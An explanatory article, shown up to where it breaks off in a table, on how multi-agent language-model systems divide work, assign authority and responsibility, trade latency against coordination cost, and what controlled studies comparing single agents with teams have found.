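# Multi-agent AI systems: delegation, responsibility and limits on what each agent may do

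## How a system of several agents divides its work

In a multi-agent AI system, several agents, each running on a language model, work on parts of one task and pass their results to each other or to a program that combines them. A language model on its own only produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The actions are calls to tools, which are functions that the program makes available, such as a web search, a file reader or a form that submits an order. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic's description of one of its own products, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

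Suppose a firm needs 500 office chairs. It asks a multi-agent system to compare three suppliers, A, B and C, and order from the best one.

### One agent in a loop

The simplest system gives the whole job to one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this agent's loop in three equations. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which initially holds only the task. A decision function π, in practice the language model, turns that history into a tool call, αₜ = π(hₜ). The environment E returns an observation, oₜ = E(αₜ), and the program appends the pair to the history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ). In the chair purchase, the first pair might be a request for supplier A's price list and the text of that list. The last pair might be a completed order form and a confirmation number.

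These equations don't distinguish between reading and buying. Both are tool calls that the model chooses based on the same history, which includes the text of a supplier's price list alongside the firm's own instructions.

A model's context is the text it can read when it chooses its next step. A context has a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and when the history exceeds that length, the program has to drop some of it. A single agent may therefore have lost supplier A's delivery terms by the time it reaches supplier C. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to a separate memory at the start, because the system truncates any context that grows past 200,000 tokens.

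Kim and colleagues count everything one running copy of a model does in a single sequential loop as the work of one agent. An agent that drafts a comparison and then criticises its own draft is therefore still one agent.

### The same request with an orchestrator and subagents

The job can also be divided among six agents. One of them, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The other five are subagents, which are agents that receive their part of the task from another agent. Three of them are readers, one for each supplier. The fourth is an analyst that compares the suppliers, and the fifth is a buyer that places the order.

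The orchestrator starts the three readers with its first tool calls, which need careful wording. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to its task. Its early lead agents gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's searches on the supply chains of 2025. A usable instruction for the reader of supplier B might be "Find the price of 500 chairs including delivery, the delivery date and the terms for returns. Use only the supplier's own documents. Give the page for each item. Leave the comparison to the analyst."

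The readers work at the same time, each in its own context. According to Anthropic's documentation, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code, a programming assistant, starts without the user's earlier conversation and sends back only a summary. Much of the attraction is that sixty pages of catalogue stay out of the orchestrator's context. But the analyst then works from three summaries. If the reader for supplier B left out that the quoted price excludes freight, no later agent has that fact. Kim and colleagues regard this loss as unavoidable whenever agents must compress their information into messages.

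When the readers have reported, the orchestrator decides whether it has enough information or should send a reader back for more. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent had to wait for the slowest subagent in a batch to finish and could not redirect any of them in the meantime. Claude Code now starts most subagents in the background, and the main agent receives their results as notifications in a later turn. Even with this change, the analyst cannot start comparing until the readers report, and the buyer cannot order until the analyst has chosen. The orchestrator then combines the results into one answer for the firm, with the supplier, the price, the order number and the reasons.

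An orchestrator does not have to be a language model. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, a guide to Claude Code, includes an option in which a script contains the plan and launches the subagents. A script for the chair purchase would always start three readers, then the analyst, then the buyer. It would run the same steps even after supplier C went out of business, unless a programmer had planned for that case.

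### Five arrangements

A system's topology is the pattern of who may send messages to whom. Kim and colleagues distinguish it from the orchestration policy, a set of rules that determines how the system combines outputs, whether the orchestrator can override a subagent, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops. The distinction is useful because a diagram of the topology doesn't show who can overrule whom. Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements, which differ in who has control and in how many calls and rounds they need, which can be counted using formal models.

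A single-agent system has no messages between agents and no other agent that can object. If the agent misreads supplier B's price, only a tool that rejects the order or a person who checks it can stop the purchase.

In an independent arrangement, several agents work without contact, and none can overrule another. Each sends its output to an aggregator, which in the version that Kim and colleagues tested only joins the outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote. This may be good enough for the reading, since a person can compare the three reports. It suits the purchase poorly, because three agents that each hold the order form and carry out the whole task could buy 1,500 chairs instead of 500.

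The six agents described above form a centralized arrangement, in which every message passes through the orchestrator. The analyst gets the readers' reports from the orchestrator and cannot contact the readers directly. The orchestrator can reject a report and send the reader back if the policy allows it. Even without formal power to override a report, it controls what goes into the merged answer. No subagent can overrule the orchestrator, so if the orchestrator copies supplier B's price wrongly, the reader that had it right cannot correct the mistake.

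A decentralized arrangement has no orchestrator, and every agent can message every other. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, three agents debated for three rounds to try to reach a consensus. An agent that had read supplier A's terms could point out that supplier B's price leaves out freight, but the objection would count only if the other agents accepted it, because no agent can decide for the rest. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing other agents' work. In a centralized system, the orchestrator directs the work and the subagents mostly use messages to report findings. In a debate, agents use the same messages to share findings and to direct each other's work. Someone still has to decide beforehand what happens if the agents disagree after the last round, and which agent submits the form.

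A hybrid arrangement keeps the orchestrator but lets some subagents message each other directly. The analyst could ask the reader of supplier B about freight, while the orchestrator still assigned the work. Claude Code has an experimental feature of this type, off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead that creates and assigns tasks, and teammates that message one another by name and can claim the next open task. The user can also message any teammate directly.

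No single rule determines which agent can overrule another in these teams. The lead can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate can refuse with an explanation. A teammate in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval before it starts work, but the software approves the plan immediately, without the lead reviewing it. An approval step in a system diagram is therefore weak evidence that anyone reviews the work. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. No teammate can consent on the user's behalf, and a teammate that is refused an action may not pass it to another teammate to get around the refusal.

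### Splitting a task and delegating it

Dividing the purchase into three readings, a comparison and an order only splits the work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a design proposal from Google DeepMind, that delegating a task also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The agents that read the suppliers' documents get only permission to open them, while the agent that places the order gets the power to commit the firm's money. The firm can repeat a bad reading in minutes but may be unable to cancel an order, a difference that does not show on a plan where both tasks are boxes with an input and an output.

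Tomašev and colleagues want the controls on a delegated task to depend on whether its effects are reversible and how easily someone can check the result. They also distinguish narrow assignments, which the recipient carries out to a strict specification, from open-ended ones, in which it may set sub-goals and delegate parts of the work. For example, a purchasing agent has a narrow assignment if it must order 500 chairs from supplier B at the listed price. If it is told to get the best terms it can, the assignment is open-ended, and the agent might bring in others that nobody at the firm chose.

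Authority is what the system permits an agent to do and gives it the means to do, while skill is how well the agent does it. Agents with the same skill can have different authority. For example, a reader and a buyer may run on the same model, so the reader could fill in the order form just as well, but only the buyer has the form. Permission and means can also differ. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a subagent whose list of tools leaves out the editing tools but includes the command line, through which it can still change files, so the missing editing tools are a misleading guide to its authority.

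Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may be able and permitted to do a task but still be a poor judge of whether another agent is fit to take it over. They suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may grant to others, and they want any authority it passes on to be narrower than its own.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose the reader agent for supplier B reports the price of the chairs without freight, the analyst ranks B first, and the buyer places the order. With freight added, the chairs cost more than supplier A's would have. Who is responsible depends on what "responsible" means. Causally, the reader's omission led to the loss, though the orchestrator's instruction may have failed to mention freight. By role, the analyst was responsible for the comparison, and the orchestrator, or quite possibly no agent, was responsible for checking the reports.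 Moral responsibility requires someone whom it makes sense to blame, and theories of responsibility disagree about whether a language model meets that condition.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Here it probably falls on the purchasing manager who set the system to work, even though the manager read none of the price lists. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. The supplier will invoice the firm, whichever agent made the mistake.

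Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the chain of contracts. If the firm hires a purchasing service, and that service hires a reading service, the firm holds the purchasing service liable for the whole job because it has no agreement with the reading service. The purchasing service then seeks recourse from the reading service. They fear an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, since nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit agents many steps away. To prevent this, they propose a contractual stopping point where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human for new authority.

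Between companies, this is ordinary subcontracting. It is harder to apply inside one firm's system, where the reader and the buyer are parts of the same software and have no contract with each other. The proposal would have agents post a financial stake in advance, but some person or company must fund the stake and therefore bears the loss. Such a firm can still use the proposal's other requirement, a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

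### Three connected questions

Anyone who builds or buys a multi-agent system faces three questions. When does running agents at the same time reduce latency (the time from request to finished result), once the time spent assigning work, exchanging messages, and checking and merging results is counted? What limits should each agent's inputs, tools and outputs have? Who is responsible for the result?

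The answers depend on one another. Suppose the firm wants a person to approve every order. The buyer then has to send a request and wait for the reply, and if the person is away, that wait may use up all the time saved by having three readers work at once. In Anthropic's agent teams, teammates' permission requests appear in the lead's session. Anthropic acknowledges that this creates friction and advises users to approve common operations in advance, which saves time but lets the agents do more without asking.

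Keeping the order form away from the agents that read outside documents is a sensible limit, but it means the buyer acts on the analyst's choice. That choice rests on a reader's summary of a document that neither the analyst nor the buyer has opened. If the summary leaves out the freight charge, the order log will still show that the buyer followed its instructions exactly.

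## What formal models say about time and coordination

Suppose the orchestrator in the chair purchase spends 2 minutes planning, and the readers of suppliers A, B and C take 6, 9 and 14 minutes. The analyst then needs 4 minutes, the buyer 1, and the orchestrator 2 more to write up the result. One agent doing all these tasks one after another would take 38 minutes. If the three readers work at the same time, the firm waits only for the slowest, and the total is 2 + 14 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 23 minutes.

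### The longest chain of steps

Those 23 minutes are the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *TAMAS*, define it on a graph in which each node is a piece of work and each arrow shows that one piece uses the output of another. If t(o) is the time that piece o takes, the latency is

T = max over all paths p of Σ t(o), summed over the pieces o on p.

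Cost is the sum over every piece of work, C = Σ c(o), including work that is not on the longest path. Time depends only on the longest path, so the firm would still wait 23 minutes if the reader for supplier A finished in 1 minute instead of 6. Cutting the time of the reader for supplier C from 14 minutes to 5 would save only 5 minutes, because the reader for supplier B would then be the slowest at 9.

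Shi and colleagues train an orchestrator on this distinction. They report that it more than halved latency compared with other learned multi-agent systems. During training, each piece of work receives a share of the penalty for lateness, w(o) = ℓ(o)/T, where ℓ(o) is the length of the longest path through it. In the example, T is 23 minutes. The longest path through the reader for supplier C takes all 23 minutes, so its weight is 1. The longest path through the reader for supplier A takes 15 minutes, so its weight is 15/23, or about 0.65.

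*Orchestra-o1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the time a single round of delegation takes. If an orchestrator has K subtasks ready, with running times δ₁ to δ_K, doing them in turn takes the sum of those times. Doing them in parallel takes the longest of those times plus a synchronization time, δ_sync. Parallel work is therefore faster exactly when δ_sync is smaller than the sum minus the longest time. For the three readers, this means synchronization must take less than 29 − 14 = 15 minutes. Even with no synchronization time, the reading goes only 29/14, or about 2.1, times faster, because three readers give a threefold gain only if they all take equally long.

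The formula assumes that the subtasks are independent and don't change anything they share while they run. Agents that open separate catalogues meet these conditions, but two buyers spending from the same budget don't, because each order changes what the other can afford.

A system that works in rounds can also take longer than its critical path. Suppose each reading leads to a credit check on the supplier. The reading takes 6 minutes for A and 14 for C, and the check takes 10 minutes for A and 3 for C. A's chain lasts 16 minutes and C's lasts 17, so both could be finished after 17 minutes. An orchestrator that waits for every reading before starting any check needs 14 + 10 = 24 minutes.

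### The part that cannot be divided

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on machines with several processors, which engineers now call Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job has to run in sequence, n workers can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most

1 / (f + (1 − f)/n).

As n grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, so the factor can never exceed 1/f. In the chair purchase, everything except the reading takes 9 of the 38 minutes. Even if the firm could divide the reading among any number of agents, the purchase would be at most 38/9, or about 4.2, times as fast. If a manager then needs 20 minutes to approve the order, the sequential part grows to 29 of 58 minutes and the limit falls to 2.

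The law overstates the benefit of large teams because it leaves out the work that each extra worker creates. An extra subagent needs instructions, and someone has to read its report.

### A cost for every report

A simple way to include this cost is to charge a fixed time for each subagent:

T(n) = s + W/n + cn.

Here s is the time for indivisible steps, W is the divisible work, n is the number of subagents, and c is the time the orchestrator spends briefing one subagent and merging its report. The example uses illustrative values, not measurements from a real system: s = 5, W = 60 and c = 1.5 minutes. The right-hand column of the table shows the same job if half of the 60 minutes is strictly sequential, which raises s to 35 and lowers W to 30.

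| Subagents | All 60 minutes divisible | Only 30 minutes divisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5 min | 66.5 min |
| 3 | 29.5 min | 49.5 min |
| 6 | 24 min | 49 min |
| 12 | 28 min | 55.5 min |

The minimum lies where the derivative, −W/n² + c, equals zero, which gives n = √(W/c). If all the work can be divided, that is √40, or about 6.3. A seventh subagent would save 1.43 minutes of reading but add 1.5 minutes of merging. Under Amdahl's law alone, the time would fall towards 5 minutes as the team grew, but with merging time included it never gets much below 24.

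If half the work is sequential, the best number of subagents falls to √20, or about 4.5, and the task takes 48.5 minutes with either four or five. Most of the time saved comes from the first three subagents, and going from three to six saves only another half minute.

Cost rises with each added subagent. If an agent's working time is a fair measure of cost, the fully divisible job uses 5 + 60 + 1.5n agent-minutes, which is 69.5 for three subagents, 74 for six and 83 for twelve. A firm that valued a minute of its own waiting as much as a minute of agent time would do best with four or five subagents rather than six.

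The term cn applies when the orchestrator handles the reports one after another and each takes equally long. If the orchestrator has to compare every report with every other to check for contradictions, the merging time grows faster than n.

### Calls, rounds and messages in the five arrangements

Kim and colleagues count the model calls, sequential depth and messages for the five arrangements they compare. Here k is the maximum number of steps in one agent's loop, n is the number of agents, r is the number of orchestrator rounds, and d is the number of debate rounds. In the hybrid, p is the number of rounds of messages between subagents, and m is the average number of requests in each round. An expression such as O(nk) means that the count grows in proportion to n times k.

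| Arrangement | Model calls | Sequential depth | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | O(k) | k | 0 |
| Independent | O(nk) + O(1) | k | 1 |
| Centralized | O(rnk) + O(r) | r | r·n |
| Decentralized | O(dnk) + O(1) | d | d·n |
| Hybrid | O(rnk) + O(r) + O(p) | r | r·n + p·m |

A single agent makes one call per step, in sequence, so its depth is k, and it sends no messages. Independent agents make n times as many calls, plus a fixed amount of work to join the outputs. Their depth is still k because they run in parallel. In the table, the hand-over to the aggregator counts as one exchange.

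In the centralized arrangement, each of n subagents takes up to k steps per round, and the orchestrator adds one or more calls of its own. The orchestrator exchanges one message with each subagent per round, for a total of r·n messages over r rounds. Decentralized agents do the same amount of work in each debate round, with no orchestrator calls but a final step to settle the consensus. Each agent contributes once per round, for a total of d·n messages over d rounds. The hybrid arrangement has the centralized counts plus the messages subagents send each other. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues give the hybrid's total as O((r + p)·n·k), which counts each round of messages between subagents as a full round of work.

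This example assumes k = 10, three agents, two orchestrator rounds and three debate rounds, with constant factors set to 1. Under these assumptions, the single agent makes 10 calls, the independent agents make 31, the centralized system makes 62 and the decentralized system makes 91.

The depth column lists model calls for a single agent but rounds for a centralized system, so it is easy to misread. One round can contain ten calls in a row, so two rounds can form a chain of 20 calls plus the orchestrator's own, compared with ten for the single agent. The centralized system saves time only if dividing the task gives each subagent a much shorter loop. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues gave each agent in a team fewer steps so that the team's total matched the single agent's, so k is not the same in every row.

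The message count d·n also understates how much the agents in a debate have to read. If every agent reads all the others' contributions, each of the n agents reads n − 1 contributions per round, for a total of n(n − 1) readings. That is 6 readings for three agents, 30 for six and 132 for twelve, so doubling the team multiplies the reading by more than four. At 500 tokens per contribution, three agents read a total of 3,000 tokens per round, and twelve read 66,000. Reading time grows more slowly than token cost because the agents read simultaneously and each reads only n − 1 contributions.

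In a centralized system, the number of reports grows only in proportion to n, but the orchestrator has to read them all, and its reading time lies on the critical path.

### Choosing between sequence, fan-out and hierarchy

These counts describe an arrangement that somebody has already chosen. *The Orchestrator Bottleneck* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, treats the choice as a problem of minimizing a weighted combination of cost and latency. The thresholds at which the best strategy changes depend on how long the chain of dependent subtasks is, how the agents' costs compare, and how many subtasks can run at once.

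Their workshop slides state the conditions in words:

- Sequential delegation, one subtask at a time, is best when the outputs are tightly coupled and each result determines what the next agent needs to know. The analyst's choice and the buyer's order are an example.
- Parallel fan-out, in which independent subtasks all start together, is best when the dependency graph is shallow and many subtasks can run at once, as with the three readings.
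- Hierarchical decomposition is best when the task separates into clusters that have dependencies inside them. A firm fitting out an office could give chairs, desks and lighting each to a sub-orchestrator with its own readers and analyst.

In the T(n) example, a hierarchy can save time on merging. Twelve subagents under one orchestrator take 28 minutes, 18 of them for merging. If three sub-orchestrators each merge four reports in parallel, that step takes 6 minutes, and the top orchestrator then needs 4.5 minutes to merge the three combined reports. The total falls to 5 + 5 + 6 + 4.5 = 20.5 minutes, compared with 24 minutes for the best flat team, which has six subagents under one orchestrator. The flat team is faster if the sub-orchestrators' own planning adds more than 3.5 minutes.

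Paul and Nandy assume a registry that lists what each agent can do, what it costs and its trust boundaries, and that the dependencies between subtasks are known before any subtask starts. The second assumption is realistic for a fixed workflow such as processing invoices, but less so for research, where an orchestrator may have to add another reader because of what the first reports contain.

*The Orchestrator Bottleneck* also presents a system, OrchestRAte, that analyses the dependency graph of each request and picks a strategy. On document processing, compliance review and incident triage, it cut costs by 28 to 42% compared with always working in sequence. According to the abstract, quality fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. Running the same calls in parallel does not make them cheaper, so some of the saving must come from fewer, shorter or cheaper calls, but the slides give no breakdown.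 On highly parallel tasks, a system that always ran subtasks in parallel was still the fastest, because it did not have to choose a strategy.

When the orchestrator used more than about 15% of the total token budget, coordination overhead reduced the advantage of the hierarchical strategies. This threshold comes from observations on three benchmarks, not from the formal model, so I don't expect it to hold exactly for other work.

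A program also needs a numerical threshold to decide when subtasks are "tightly coupled". *AdaptOrch* (2026), another system that picks an arrangement for each task, stops running subtasks in parallel when their coupling exceeds a set threshold. With the threshold below 0.3, it ran tasks in sequence that it could have divided. Results became inconsistent when the threshold was above 0.8, because it ran tightly coupled subtasks in parallel. It performed best at 0.6, with little change between 0.5 and 0.7. *AdaptOrch* tuned this value on 180 held-out problems from three benchmarks covering programming, science questions and questions that combine several documents, so a purchasing system would need its own calibration.

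### Tasks too small to delegate

A lone agent has no subagents to brief and no reports to merge, so it finishes the job in W minutes if the 5 minutes in s are also entirely overhead from delegation. A team with three subagents takes 5 + W/3 + 4.5 minutes, which equals W when W is 14.25. No other team size breaks even on a shorter job. A 10-minute job would take a team at least 12.8 minutes, so delegation would make it slower, however good the subagents were.

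The break-even point depends heavily on what the 5 minutes in s cover. If a lone agent would also have to spend them, for example on understanding the request, two subagents break even once the divisible work reaches 6 minutes. In either case, delegating adds the same fixed time to a short job as to a long one, but a team can save less time on the short job.

Delegation may have benefits besides saving time. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) show theoretically that orchestration helps only if the agents differ in performance or cost. Their framework concerns which agent, human or artificial, should get a piece of work. If all the candidates are equally good and cost the same, effort spent choosing between them is wasted. This is consistent with the T(n) example, in which six identical subagents finish sooner because they work at the same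 time.

### Retries, lost context and errors

T(n) is the time needed when the work is divided into equal parts that always succeed. Suppose instead that each of six subagents has a 10% chance of having to repeat its 10 minutes of work once. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, in which case the job takes at least 34 minutes instead of 24. On average the repeats add 4.7 minutes, about a fifth of the original 24. A lone agent doing the same six parts in turn would lose 6 minutes on average, but that is at most a tenth of the 60 or 65 minutes it otherwise needs.

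Uneven running times have a similar effect, because a larger team is more likely to include one very slow member. They can also help a little if the orchestrator merges each report as it arrives, because some of the merging is then done while other agents are still running.

More seriously, T(n) contains no term for whether the answer is right. It gives 24 minutes for six subagents even if one left the freight charge out of its report. *OrchBench* (2026), a benchmark that simulates plans for dividing work and scores them, tracks whether each subtask receives the outputs it depends on. But a single combined score can favour a plan that loses information. Plans for tasks with little parallel work missed the most of these transfers, yet they got the highest final scores because the score also rewards speed and low token use. Plans for highly parallel tasks passed on almost everything but scored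 lower because the additional agents didn't fully make up for the overhead of coordinating them.

At least one of the omissions makes large teams look worse than they are. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study on working out value-added tax, varies how finely a system splits the same tax decision. The subtasks' dependency order stays fixed, but a finer split lets two of them run in parallel once the jurisdiction and the classification are known. A finer split also multiplies calls and handoffs, but it gives the system more points at which to check an intermediate result, a benefit that T(n) leaves out. The study therefore measures accuracy, token cost and latency separately for each split. It excludes a split that adds calls without improving accuracy, but may keep a slightly less accurate one if it is much cheaper or faster.

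## What controlled comparisons of one agent and several have found

The latency formulas don't measure whether the answer is right, so we need experiments to find out whether a team does a job as well as one agent. A fair experiment is hard to set up because a team usually makes more model calls. If the team scores higher, one agent given as many calls might have done just as well. Controlled comparisons therefore hold some resource equal, such as steps, tokens, money or clock time, and their results depend heavily on which one.

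### 260 configurations on six benchmarks

The broadest comparison comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested one agent against independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. They used nine models: GPT-5 and two smaller versions, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. The tasks came from six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In total, they tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement of agents and a benchmark. Four benchmarks have 45 configurations each, and the two software benchmarks have 40 each because Claude Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available for them.

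All arrangements had the same tools and task prompts. The table gives average scores across models, with each team's change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Junior analysts' questions | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
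| WorkBench | Routine office work | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software faults | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

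The largest gain for teams was 28 percentage points, on the finance questions, and the largest loss was 40 points, in crafting. Across all 24 pairings of a benchmark with a team arrangement, teams lowered the score by an average of 0.3%. Kim and colleagues report a 95% interval of −58.7% to +77.2% for this mean, but the interval describes the spread of the 24 results rather than the uncertainty of the mean.

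Across all six benchmarks, a single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks in an average of 7.2 turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Centralized teams succeeded on 46.3% in 27.7 turns, decentralized teams on 47.7% in 26.1, and hybrid teams on 45.2% in 44.3. Independent teams took only 11.4 turns but succeeded on 37.0%. Centralized teams therefore took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent for about the same success rate. The overall average is of little use for a particular task, though, because it combines a benchmark on which every team did much better than the single agent with one on which every team did much worse.

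### Why splitting helped with finance and harmed crafting

Execution traces, the step-by-step logs of what agents did, suggest a reason for the contrast. In a finance example, the single agent searched the web for news of a merger and then looked through company filings in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database. It spent turns 3 to 7 following one lead after another and still did not search widely enough. In the centralized team, one agent took regulatory news, another took the filings and a third took the effects on the business, and the orchestrator combined their findings. None of the three needed another's results before starting.

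In the crafting example, the task was to make a diorite wall. The single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall, in three turns. The team split the task among three agents. One researched the recipe, although the lookup is instantaneous. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting, the only necessary step. The agents then had to exchange messages to combine their work.

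A task's difficulty seems to matter less than whether its parts depend on each other. Kim and colleagues rate each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) get almost the same rating despite their opposite results. However, the rating is not an independent predictor of team results, because one of its three components is how much performance teams lost on the benchmark.

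The traces are illustrations, and the experiment's step limits may also have contributed to the teams' results. A single agent could take up to ten steps, while each agent in a centralized or decentralized team could take three per round. That limit could hurt performance on a crafting task that requires a long unbroken sequence of steps, even if the agents communicated perfectly.

### The error factors

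One of the study's best-known claims is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimate these factors from token patterns in the execution traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factors are not ratios of failure rates. A single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no team could fail 17 times as often. The researchers also define a task-level factor, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the overall success rates, it is 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones.

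The trace-level factors did little to predict team performance. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that estimates each configuration's score from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, one agent's score, and coordination measures such as error amplification. A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if no real effect existed, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The p-value was 0.658 for error amplification alone and 0.332 for its combination with the number of tools. Its combination with the single-agent score was significant, at 0.022, but was no longer significant after a correction for testing 19 predictors at once.

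The study uses only one error factor for each arrangement across all six benchmarks, so the regression can't properly separate the spread of errors from other differences between arrangements, such as the number of turns. Adding all the coordination measures and their interactions also improved its predictions very little. The full equation accounts for about 37% of the variation in configurations held back from the fitting, compared with 36% for a version with only the model's ability, the tools and the number of agents.

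Checking may still help, since independent teams, which had no checking, had the lowest success rate overall. But a designer who expects an orchestrator to cut failures to a quarter would be relying on a number that doesn't measure the failure rate.

### The 45% threshold

The other well-known claim is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This figure comes from the ratio of two regression coefficients, 0.040 for the number of agents and −0.236 for the interaction between that number and the single-agent score. The ratio puts the turning point 0.170 standard deviations above the average single-agent score, or at about 45%. The coefficient for the number of agents is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.487), so the exact turning point would be uncertain even if the interaction were firmly established.

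The interaction has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 configurations are treated as independent, but they are not fully independent because forty or more share each benchmark and its peculiarities. When Kim and colleagues clustered the results by benchmark, the p-value rose to 0.105, and they call the pattern directional. A separate correction for testing many predictors gave 0.084. The evidence for their claim that tasks with many tools suffer most from coordination overhead also weakens after clustering, with the p-value rising from 0.002 to 0.205.

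Even so, their conclusion presents the threshold as a confirmed finding, with p = 0.004 after clustering. That p-value is for a different term in the regression, the single-agent score by itself, which has a positive coefficient. It shows that tasks one agent does well also tend to go well in other arrangements, but it is not evidence that teams gain less on those tasks.

Kim and colleagues also report that the threshold matched the outcome in 94% of 16 cases, each pairing one model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. In their table of individual scores, the threshold matches the outcome in 15 of the 16 cases if a team counts as better whenever the best of the four arrangements beats the single agent. It matches in 13 (81%) if the average of the four has to beat the single agent.

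Picking the best of four team scores after seeing the results favours the rule where the single agent scored low, because one of the four is likely to be higher by luck. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task changes it by five percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 15% alone and 20% in its best team, a difference of one task. Chance can also favour the rule where the single agent scored high, since a model that was lucky alone will probably do worse on its next run, whether alone or in a team. Both benchmarks were also among the six used to fit the equation, so the match is not a test on new data.

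Some results don't fit a sharp cut-off at 45%. On the finance questions, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above the threshold, and 79% in centralized teams. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged 34.4%, well below the threshold, yet three of the four team arrangements lowered the score. Teams plausibly still gain less where one agent already does well, because there are fewer failures left to correct, but the structure of the task seems a better guide to whether a team will help than the 45% threshold.

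The regression also correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid would do best with all three, but a centralized or decentralized team did better each time. On this benchmark, the best teams still outperformed the single agents, which reached 45%, 36% and 34%, compared with 48 to 50% for the teams.

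### What a matched budget measures

The comparison is meant to give one agent and a team the same resources, but the paper gives three accounts of how. One is that the maximum total number of steps was equal, and another is that the reasoning tokens were equal, at an average of 4,800 per trial. The settings in the appendix don't fit either account very well, because they allow a single agent ten steps, while three subagents taking three steps each over five rounds could take 45, not counting the orchestrator's steps.

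The efficiency measurements support this. The single agent had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens on the study's scale, and the centralized team had 21.5. Since their success rates were nearly equal, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' average result is weaker than it looks, because they used more computation and gained nothing. Some of the gain on the finance questions may also come from the extra computation rather than from dividing the work.

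Even a comparison with perfectly matched budgets would measure only efficiency, meaning how much success a system gets from a given amount of work. It would not measure latency, which depends on the longest chain of steps rather than the total amount of work.

The turn counts give a rough estimate of how long each system would take. If every turn took equally long and a team's three agents always worked at the same time, the centralized team's 27.7 turns would take as long as 9.2 turns in sequence, and the decentralized team's 26.1 as long as 8.7. Both are longer than the single agent's 7.2. Only the independent team would finish sooner, after 3.8. Real turns vary in length, and a team may well be faster than these averages suggest on a finance question that divides neatly. On a typical task in this study, though, the centralized and decentralized teams probably would not have answered sooner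 than the single agent.

### LAMaS: shorter chains inside a team

Two other studies did measure clock time. Shi and colleagues built LAMaS, the orchestrator that learns from penalties on the critical path. For each question, it assembles a graph of operators, which are pieces of work such as writing a solution or testing code. Most of the parallel work produces competing answers to the same question, and a last step selects one. This differs from giving each agent a separate part of a task.

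LAMaS has two safeguards against trading accuracy for speed. During training, Shi and colleagues set a minimum average accuracy, and the reward for correct answers automatically rises when accuracy falls below it. When the system is running, a small controller checks how many operators have finished and how far their answers agree. It can then cancel work that hasn't started, but work already under way finishes.

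The tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), writing short programs (HumanEval), competition mathematics (MATH) and professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro). The baselines were three other systems that learn how to arrange agents, plus simple methods with no team. One simple method is self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. The table gives seconds per question and accuracy.

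| Benchmark | One direct answer | Self-consistency | Fastest other learned team | LAMaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
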